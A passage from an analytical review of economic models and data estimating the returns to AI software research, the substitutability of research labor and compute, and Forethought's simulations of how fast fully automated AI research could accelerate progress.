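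It is also unclear whether papers measure total effort or only labor. If they measure only labor, 1.89 is too high even before the correction, for the same reason that 1.3 was too high for OpenAI. Gundlach and colleagues assume that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, a rate of 1.41. If compute for experiments grew as fast and had a weight of 0.67, total effort grew at a rate of 1.14 and r is 0.97. The two estimates would then be almost the same. The close match is partly luck, because the weight is borrowed and the growth rate is for final training runs rather than experiments. But it suggests that the paper count gives a higher r mainly because it leaves out compute.

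### How fast efficiency would have to grow

In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho writes that his best guess of faster efficiency growth, tenfold a year, should raise estimates of r several-fold. If nothing else changes, however, r only roughly doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor, and going from threefold to tenfold raises g_A from 1.1 to 2.3.

In the table, OpenAI's staff and compute growth are the same as before, and only the efficiency rate changes. The last column gives the corrected r for a compute share of 0.67, with the values for shares of 0.75 and 0.59 in brackets.

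| Efficiency growth per year | g_A | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 (0.23–0.40) |
| 6-fold | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.51 (0.38–0.66) |
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.66 (0.48–0.85) |
| 16-fold | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.79 (0.58–1.02) |
| 60-fold | 4.1 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.17 (0.86–1.51) |

Without the correction, r passes 1 when efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, only slightly faster than Ho and Whitfill assume. With compute fixed, efficiency has to grow about 33-fold a year for r to pass 1. The required growth ranges from 15-fold if the compute share is 0.59 to 116-fold if it is 0.75.

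The two fastest rates in the table come from Scher's work on catch-up, so they are a poor guide to progress at the frontier. The sixfold and tenfold rates are more relevant here, and with compute fixed, neither brings r to 1 at any of the three compute shares.

Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If outside work on data grew faster than OpenAI's own staff and compute, even estimates based on these rates overstate how productive its researchers are.

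Some efficiency gains come from larger training runs rather than new ideas, and Ho thinks this could make estimates of r drastically too high. If the 1.1 includes the 0.49 a year implied by Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs, research produced only the remaining 0.61. The OpenAI estimate then falls to 0.53, or to 0.17 with compute fixed. This adjustment is probably too large for the years after 2022, when developers had long since stopped using LSTMs, but the average since 2012 does include the switch to transformers.

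Ho concludes that faster software progress makes an acceleration more likely and dependence on training compute makes it less likely. On balance, he considers an acceleration less likely than he did before the review, but he does not rule it out.

### Research outside the company

OpenAI's researchers also read papers from universities and other companies, so counting only OpenAI's own staff and compute understates the effort behind its progress, just as counting only language papers leaves out vision research. Ho and Whitfill expect that including academic research would raise r, because universities have probably added researchers and compute more slowly than AI companies have. They point out that private companies own a growing share of large chip clusters and that universities produce a shrinking share of notable AI models. They do not calculate a corrected value because nobody knows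 how much compute academic researchers used over the years.

Suppose half of the relevant effort was academic and grew at 0.2 a year, while the other half grew at OpenAI's 1.15. Total effort would then have grown at 0.68, and r would be 1.6 instead of 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill also say the effect may be smaller, because academics mostly test their ideas on small models and it is often unclear whether those ideas will work at the scale of a frontier model. If this makes outside ideas much less useful, they should get little weight. With a weight of 10 percent instead of 50 percent, total effort grew at 1.06 a year, and r is 1.04.

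A higher r from counting academia would not necessarily make acceleration more likely. If OpenAI's AI systems can produce the ideas that academics used to supply, their work adds to the total and soon dominates it, so the full 1.6 applies before the correction for compute. But academic and company research may instead complement each other, for example because universities explore strange ideas that companies then make practical. If the two kinds of research combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and academic effort stops growing, only half of the 1.6 counts. That gives 0.81, less than the 0.96 Ho and Whitfill got by ignoring academia.

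## Whether more researchers can make up for fixed compute: four AI companies

The correction that cut OpenAI's r from 0.96 to 0.32 depends on the Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes how well research labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got one estimate in which labor replaces compute easily and another in which labor can hardly replace compute at all.

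### A function with adjustable substitution

Whitfill and Wu use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which includes Cobb-Douglas as a special case:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As before, F is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is research labor. The weight on compute, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. The function raises both inputs to the power ρ (rho), takes their weighted average and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), determines ρ and therefore whether the more plentiful or the scarcer input dominates the average.

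Suppose γ is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labor rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and more labor could never bring it above 2. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

### The condition for explosive growth

Once AI systems do all the research, labor L is proportional to efficiency A, while compute K stays fixed. In the Jones law, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) F^λ, so whether growth speeds up depends on how F responds as L rises.

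If σ is above 1, then ρ is positive, so L^ρ grows without limit while K^ρ stays the same. Labor eventually accounts for nearly all of F, so F rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth is explosive if λ > β, which is the original condition that r exceeds 1.

If σ is 1, the condition is the Cobb-Douglas one, (1 − γ)λ > β. Ho and Whitfill put γ, the compute share, at 0.67.

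If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and F approaches but never exceeds γ^(1/ρ)K. With effort at this ceiling, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it rises only if β < 0. Proportional gains would then get easier as efficiency rises, and a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

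These three conditions describe the long run. At any moment, growth speeds up only if λ times the current elasticity of effort with respect to labor exceeds β. In a field with λ at 1 and β at 0.67, r is 1.5. If σ is 2.58 and the elasticity starts at 0.33, progress slows at first, even though r is well above 1, and accelerates only after research labor has grown about tenfold.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

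Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies respond to prices. Like Ho and Whitfill, they assume that a company splits its budget between compute and staff in the most productive way. With a CES function, this gives

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of a line through the data is then an estimate of σ.

If compute halves in price relative to wages and a company responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1 and the split of spending between compute and employees stays the same. If the company quadruples its compute per employee, σ is 2 and compute's share of spending rises. If the company doesn't change its compute per employee, σ is 0 and compute's share falls.

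The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and all end in 2024. The regressions use 27 company-years, although the periods that Whitfill and Wu list add up to only 25.

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data provider, and again do not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu take wages from the financial statements of DeepMind up to 2023 and of OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and fill the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental rate of the chips each company probably used, adjusted for chip speed.

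Research compute is the least reliable figure. Whitfill and Wu estimate each company's yearly training compute from its published models, then divide by three to get research compute, using the same factor for every company and year. That factor comes from a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

### Two opposite answers

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, so compute and labor look like strong substitutes.

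Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run,

E = x × (research compute)/(training compute)

where x measures how far below frontier scale an experiment can be and still be informative. If a company has as much compute for research as for training, and experiments at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 of them. More efficient algorithms do not raise E, because they stretch research compute and training compute equally.

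In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The same history can support both answers, as a hypothetical company shows. Over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. The company grows to ten times as many employees and uses 1,000 times as much compute, both for research and for its largest training run. Compute per employee rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, so σ is 2.

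The company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. Each experiment takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. This 100-fold rise in price led to only a tenfold cut in experiments per employee, so σ is 0.5. In both calculations, the company's spending on compute rose tenfold relative to its spending on staff. Such a rise suggests that the two inputs are substitutes when the price has fallen, as it has for compute, and complements when the price has risen, as it has for experiments.

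### How robust the two results are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods. The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data, except in the last row.

| Variation | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
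| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the right-hand column but not for the left. There, σ falls to 0.89 with the other compute prices, slightly on the side of complements. With data from 2020 onwards it is 1.49, less than one standard error above 1. The evidence that labor can easily replace raw compute therefore depends on the early years and on one way of calculating compute prices.

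The right-hand column looks more stable than it is, largely because of the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Because of the assumption, the same numbers also appear on both sides of the regression. In the second model, training compute is one of the predictors of research compute per employee, but the research compute figures are just the training figures divided by three. The estimate of σ therefore reflects only how headcount varies with prices at a given level of training compute. A σ of −0.10 means that when compute was 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies had about 0.1 percent more staff than otherwise expected from their training compute. This is a finding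 about hiring, and the data contain no case of a company running more or fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu see an advantage in each model. The raw-compute model has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't change its estimate of σ, and the estimate changes drastically. This argument against the raw-compute model is weaker than it seems, because any error in the training figures also appears in the ratio used as the regression's dependent variable. Neither result is strong enough to replace the assumption that σ is 1.

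### What company accounts add

Newer figures contradict the one-third ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to the final training of released models. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange in January 2026. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

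By this measure, OpenAI's other research spending was about nine times its spending on final training runs, instead of a third of it. The discrepancy probably comes partly from counting experimental runs as training. A constant error would not affect either estimate of σ, because only changes in the ratio matter. If research compute grew faster than final training compute, however, the companies could run more and more near-frontier experiments, but the second model treats that number as constant. No company has published the ratio over enough years to check.

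The accounts of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai support the compute share that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. Epoch AI lists $142 million of research compute and $48 million of staff costs at MiniMax for the first three quarters of 2025, and $183 million and $72 million at Z.ai for the first half. Compute makes up 75 percent of the combined total at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai. The staff costs may include people who don't do research, in which case compute's share of research spending would be higher.

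Anthropic's prospectus gives a reason to doubt the method. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Such a company can't adjust its compute to this year's prices, so it will look less responsive to prices than it would like to be, which would make the estimate of σ too low. If the four companies faced similar shortages between 2014 and 2024, the slope partly measures how many chips they could get.

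### How low the ceiling could be

If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how far research can speed up, and the next question is where that limit lies. Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on estimates of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing and argued that a similar value in AI would end any acceleration before software became ten times more efficient.

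Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI. He calculates the maximum pace of progress with unlimited research labor and today's compute, assuming the two inputs have equal weight. The table converts his values of ρ into σ and adds the maximums for a compute weight of 0.67, with λ at 1.

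| σ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 14 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 55 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Economists' estimates of σ for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought argues that most of this range is too low for AI, because a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. Researchers with unlimited help could improve every part of the training process, design better experiments and stop bad ones early, whereas a washing machine factory offers no comparable savings. Davidson concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

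This value of σ is a judgment rather than a measurement, because it is derived from a ceiling that seems reasonable. It also depends on the equal weights. With a compute weight of 0.67, a ceiling of 30 requires a σ of about 0.89.

Even a σ slightly below 1 matters a lot in the long run, but less at the start. With equal weights and a thousand times as much labor, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labor, the figures are 316 and 20.

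Davidson also objects to extrapolating so far from ordinary industries. The underlying studies typically cover labor-to-capital ratios that vary by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would raise the ratio by many factors of ten. Substitution also tends to be easier over longer periods, possibly because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Automated researchers might reorganize their work within weeks. The objection to extrapolating also applies to Whitfill and Wu's estimates, since their data come from companies that had very little automated labor.

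### Whether experiments have to be large

The intuitive argument for a compute bottleneck is that researchers can't tell whether an idea works without trying it at scale. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look good only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time, so a laboratory limited to small models might have abandoned the idea.

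The University of Chicago review that Epoch AI published gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

The Chicago team also trained a small language model with 165 million parameters. Together, three techniques that help at any scale cut the compute it needed by a factor of about 3.5, so small experiments can find real improvements. But the team estimates a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more from scale-dependent advances such as the transformer. The team tested only one model size, so the evidence that these advances depend on scale comes mostly from earlier publications.

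Forethought's main counterargument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If the compute needed per experiment falls exactly as fast as efficiency rises, both inputs to research grow in proportion to A, so the condition for acceleration is λ > β for any σ, not only in the Cobb-Douglas case.

This also affects Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. If better methods made experiments cheaper, the price of an experiment fell much faster than the price of compute. Suppose that each year compute became 25 percent cheaper relative to wages and efficiency tripled. The estimate of σ would then fall from 2.58 to about 1.3, still above 1 but much closer to it.

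A skeptic can answer that small experiments that use less compute don't help if only near-frontier ones are informative. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress would then have slowed over the past ten years, and it has not. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell.

The Chicago review calls this a fair point but suggests that it overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small compared with the training of GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and it is probably large enough to show which ideas depend on scale. If so, an experiment's absolute size matters, not its size relative to the frontier. A company with fixed hardware could still run such experiments, though it couldn't move on to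 larger ones.

A company could also stop making its best model more capable and instead train models of the same quality with less and less compute. Each near-frontier experiment would need less compute, so the number of experiments would rise along with efficiency. The company would use the efficiency gains to speed up research and run more copies of its AI systems, and it could return to building better models later.

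Better judgment could make each experiment more valuable. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Whitfill and Wu count all employees as equal, so their σ is weak evidence of what smarter or faster researchers could do with the same chips.

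Running and training AI systems also take compute, and Cunningham and colleagues list each as a separate possible bottleneck on progress. If hardware is fixed, chips that are running automated researchers can't be used for experiments.

Davidson and Ho disagree more about the arguments than about the outcome. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software efficiency could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15 percent chance of a similar rise within a year.

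Recent history can't settle whether more researchers can make up for fixed compute, because compute has kept growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that total compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Tadepalli, who presented a model in October 2026, leaves a full account of compute's role to future research, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ directly.

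## Forethought's forecasts from measured returns

Two reports from Forethought make forecasts even though nobody yet knows how well research labor can replace compute. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson asked whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden simulated how fast and how far such an acceleration would go. Both reports rely mainly on the r of 1.4 for computer vision, then adjust it for the ways automated research on fixed hardware would differ. The adjustments influence the result more than the data does. In the second report, the adjustments first raise r from 1.4 to 4 and then lower it to 1.2.

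### From 1.4 to a range of 0.5 to 2

Eth and Davidson consider vision more relevant to frontier AI than the other fields with estimates of r, which range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general, using a survey of many classes of algorithms in which the median class became 28 percent more efficient each year on very large problems. To approximate growth in research effort, they use the growth of computing in the United States between 1970 and 2014, when programming jobs increased 12-fold, master's degrees in computer science 20-fold and bachelor's degrees 25-fold. This growth is about 7 percent a year, so r is 28/7, or 4.

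Measuring workforce growth by jobs or by degrees makes little difference, since the continuous growth rates give values of r from 3.4 to 4.4. The variation between algorithms matters much more. Nearly half of the algorithm classes barely improved, which implies an r near zero, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency at least once a year, which implies an r above 10. Also, most programmers and graduates never work on improving algorithms. Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this estimate.

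They then raise r for two kinds of progress that the measurements leave out. The first is work that multiplies the gains from better training. Examples are fine-tuning a model and storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. Including this work could as much as double r. Their evidence is an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain it cited for training algorithms. When two sources of progress grow equally fast and multiply each other, their product grows twice as fast as either alone, which doubles r.

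The second is new capabilities. ChatGPT was more useful than GPT-3.5, the model it was built on, in ways that efficiency measures don't capture. Eth and Davidson think this could plausibly double r again, but they have no measurement to support that.

Applying both steps in full would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. Even that range may be too high, because both steps raise the output and leave the effort unchanged. If the number of people working on post-training grew faster than the number of vision researchers, r should rise by less. The steps may also overlap, since much of what post-training achieves is new capability.

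The range of 1 to 4 applies to years when researchers' compute for experiments was growing. Eth and Davidson halve it to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. The size of this cut is also a judgment, and the compute share that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI would justify a deeper one, to a range of 0.33 to 1.3. Eth and Davidson conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is plausible but that they can't be confident either way, and a range centered on 1 doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

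### How the second report reaches 1.2

Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β, where α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labor (1 − ε in Ho and Whitfill's notation). Their r therefore already includes the correction for fixed compute.

| Step | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 | Growth in authors and one measured gain in efficiency |
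| Better training also yields more capable models | 2.8 | Small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training improvements | 4 | Judgment |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgment |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times for vision |
| Researchers use up easy ideas before full automation | 1.2 | A guess about the limits of software |

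The first adjustment converts training efficiency into research labor. A developer whose training methods become twice as efficient can train a smarter model, as if it had twice the compute. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as that improvement. They estimate 1.7 from the machine learning experiments and 2.5 from the studies of human productivity, so they use 2.

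For post-training they multiply by 1.45, less than the factor of two that the first report allowed, because such improvements might run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

The cut from 4 to 3 is small for a model in which α is 0.5. It is correct only if the useful supply of experiments had been growing a third as fast as the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden defend it by arguing that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown. If experiments had grown as fast as researchers, the cut should have been from 4 to 2, and the later steps would bring r to about 0.8.

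The next adjustment accounts for ideas that work only on larger hardware than anyone had before. In the past, each increase in scale may have brought a new supply of easy discoveries, and fixed hardware would end that supply. Davidson and Houlden estimate the effect by replacing the nine-month doubling time for vision with Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure, which compares methods at a fixed level of performance. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives about 1.7. The two studies differ in other ways, so the ratio is a rough guide to the effect of scale.

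The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, and that software will cover about 30% of the remaining distance to those limits by 2030.

Davidson and Houlden also make a separate estimate that counts only the compute needed to run a model, which avoids converting capabilities into labor. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts that compute by a factor of two to four, which reduces 1.4 to about 1. Techniques such as distillation bring it back up to between 1 and 2. They take this as a sign that r probably exceeds 1 even without new capabilities. However, this estimate omits the last three steps in the table, which together reduce r by 70 percent and would lower the range to 0.3 to 0.6. An r above 1 therefore depends on how much labor the gains in capability are worth.

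### The other inputs to the simulation

The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden draw four numbers at random for each run.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
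| p, the response of progress to more AI labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought samples p, which equals λα, rather than λ itself. The median of p is 0.3, based on a λ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5. At that median, doubling the amount of AI labor speeds up progress by 23 percent.

Surveys of AI researchers put the initial speed-up at 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. A simple calculation multiplies 30^0.3, or 2.8, for having 30 times as many researchers by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for thinking 30 times as fast, which gives about 15. Faster thinking counts for more because extra researchers get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will already have sped up research and made some of the easier discoveries.

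How far software can improve before reaching its limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching human learning would then reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10,000, give or take a factor of 100. They add possible improvements on human learning, such as more data (10- to 100,000-fold), better teaching material (3- to 300-fold) and freedom from the physical constraints of a brain (3- to 100-fold). Multiplying all the items on their list gives between 4 and 14 factors of ten. They lower the top figure to 10 because some items may count the same gain twice.

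Forethought estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten in total. The effective compute behind AI models, which combines hardware and better methods, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats each factor of ten as a year of progress. It acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. The largest historical gain it found was a 100-fold drop, over three years, in the compute needed to train a model at GPT-2's level.

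### One run with different values of r

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, measured by its value as research labor. This is faster than the doubling of training efficiency, again because they count smarter models as additional labor. A run divides the three months by the initial speed-up to get the first doubling time. After every doubling it multiplies the doubling time by

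2^(p(1/r − 1))

and subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits of software.

To express the result in years of overall AI progress, Forethought assumes that software and compute have contributed equally in recent years. A year of overall progress then equals eight doublings of software, four for software's own contribution and four to replace the contribution from compute.

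With the median values for everything except r, the formula gives a first doubling time of 3/8 of a month, or 11 days, and a distance of 88 doublings to the limits.

| r at the start | Length of the tenth doubling | Doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29 days | 14 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 12 days | 24 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 | 9 days | 36 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 days | 86 | 10.8 |

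With r at 3, software makes ten years of progress in a little over three months and then stalls just short of its limits. With r at 0.7, progress slows from the beginning, but software still makes almost twice the usual progress over the year. The outcome doesn't change sharply as r crosses 1, because even an r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after 15 doublings.

Over a single year, the initial speed-up matters as much as r. If r is 1 but the speed-up is 2 instead of 8, the first year brings only one year's worth of progress. The distance to the limits matters less near the median. With r at 1.2, putting the limits 6 years away instead of 11 reduces the first year's progress from 4.4 years' worth to 3.4.

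### The probabilities

Across many such runs, Davidson and Houlden find the following probabilities.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is roughly the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over the year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out 30 times as fast unless AI finds a radically different approach.

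They also test an objection from the first report, that training each new generation of models can take months. A company can avoid the delay by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. In the simulation, if progress previously took five doublings of software to become twice as fast, it now takes six. The probabilities change by no more than two percentage points, partly because the same adjustment also makes progress slow down more gradually after r falls below 1.

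A second variant lets AI speed up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rises to 32 percent, but the variant also starts with a higher r and more distant limits, which probably explain most of the increase.

All of these runs hold compute constant. In later work, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also include the wider economy, modeling sectors whose progress feeds into one another. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The estimate of r for software is no more certain as a result, but growth might become explosive even if software alone doesn't pass the threshold.

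### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Ho and Whitfill doubt that the Jones law can support forecasts of this kind. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In the run that starts with r at 1.2, AI labor grows nearly 50-billion-fold in one year, counting smarter models as additional labor. The closest thing to a precedent is computer vision, where the number of authors grew almost 600-fold in a decade, but it provides only one observation of progress. Eth and Davidson defend the law with evidence from several fields of technology but accept that it could be wrong. Their evidence makes the law a reasonable starting point for the first few doublings but provides very little support for applying it to the thirtieth.

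The law also sets no limit on how much parallel work can speed up progress. With p at 0.3, a billion times as much labor makes progress 500 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of outstanding researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come after others.

An alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell combines research effort and the current level of software as complements in a CES function. More research then speeds up progress only up to a limit, which rises only as software improves. If AI labor grows in step with software, the two stay in balance, so this change would mainly limit the effect of sudden jumps in research effort. The obvious example is the jump at full automation, where Davidson and Houlden already cap the speed-up at a factor of 32. Nobody has a good estimate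 of Trammell's version, which Ho and Whitfill say is harder to fit to data than the original.

### Smarter researchers and more researchers

Most of the progress in the simulation would come from AI systems becoming smarter, but the formula includes only the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. They don't think the error has a clear direction. The true r is higher if intelligence is extremely valuable in research, but lower if research output should also be measured in intelligence, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

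Davidson agrees that average researchers, however many there are, may be unable to match a genius. His method avoids that comparison by considering only small differences in ability. If slightly better researchers would speed up progress as much as tripling their number, the model counts the improvement as a tripling and assumes that the next improvement of the same size will help just as much. He concedes that unlimited gains from adding copies are unrealistic, but argues that they are a fair stand-in for continuing gains from intelligence.

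This makes the value of each improvement crucial, and Davidson has checked it a second way. His median inputs imply that ten times as much effective compute would make research four times as fast. A calculation based on a survey of AI researchers and a separate estimate of how capabilities grow with compute gave a factor of only 2.2. Taken at face value, this lower figure would replace the factor of 2 in the first adjustment with about 1.1 and reduce the median r from 1.2 to 0.7. The 2.2 figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that some of the compute goes into running more and faster copies. Still, a plausible change to this one input is enough to move the median r below the threshold.

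### Limits and false precision

Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero eventually, but they see no reason why the limit to software should lie just above human ability. Humans were merely the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and AI developers will probably use far more computation to train an automated researcher than a brain uses while growing up. This is a good argument that software has room to improve, but r could fall below 1 long before software reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden admit that the steady decline in r in their model could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop early if further gains need enormous experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

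The probabilities look more precise than the inputs allow. The 58 percent chance that r starts above 1 follows entirely from the decision to spread r evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4 and 3.6. If the median were 0.8 and the range just as wide in proportion, the chance would be about 40 percent. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers to trust at most one significant figure. Even one figure is optimistic for the chance of acceleration, because many of the adjustments that took the estimate of r from 1.4 to 1.2 were judgments.

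### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already got most of the value out of existing data and would now learn more from experiments than from further modeling. They propose several such experiments.

One experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers would train models with old and new methods on old and new data, changing one thing at a time. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a self-sustaining acceleration less likely.

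Another experiment, needed to measure ε directly, would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. A third set of experiments would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers on fixed hardware could find most improvements using little compute.

The scaling experiments have progressed the most, but those by Gundlach and colleagues and by the University of Chicago team stayed far below frontier scale. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a randomized trial of compute budgets, though Whitfill and Wu plan one. There also seems to be no controlled study that separates the effects of data from those of methods in frontier models. The compute required is a large part of the reason. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which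 only a few organizations have.

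## The 2026 estimate, when AI already does part of the research

Researchers estimated r for chess engines, computer vision and OpenAI using data from years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of Anthropic's code and leading some of its research, so a count of people no longer covers all the work. Cunningham and eight coauthors published a model of this situation in September 2026. Two of them, Whitfill and Wu, had earlier tried to estimate how well labor replaces compute. The group concludes that the feedback from AI to its own research is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

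### From one feedback loop to several

Cunningham and colleagues begin with the Jones law, which has a single loop in which the level of efficiency affects how fast researchers can raise it further. They measure the strength of each link in a loop as an elasticity. With a fixed number of researchers, progress accelerates only if a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises absolute progress per year, dA/dt, by more than 1 percent.

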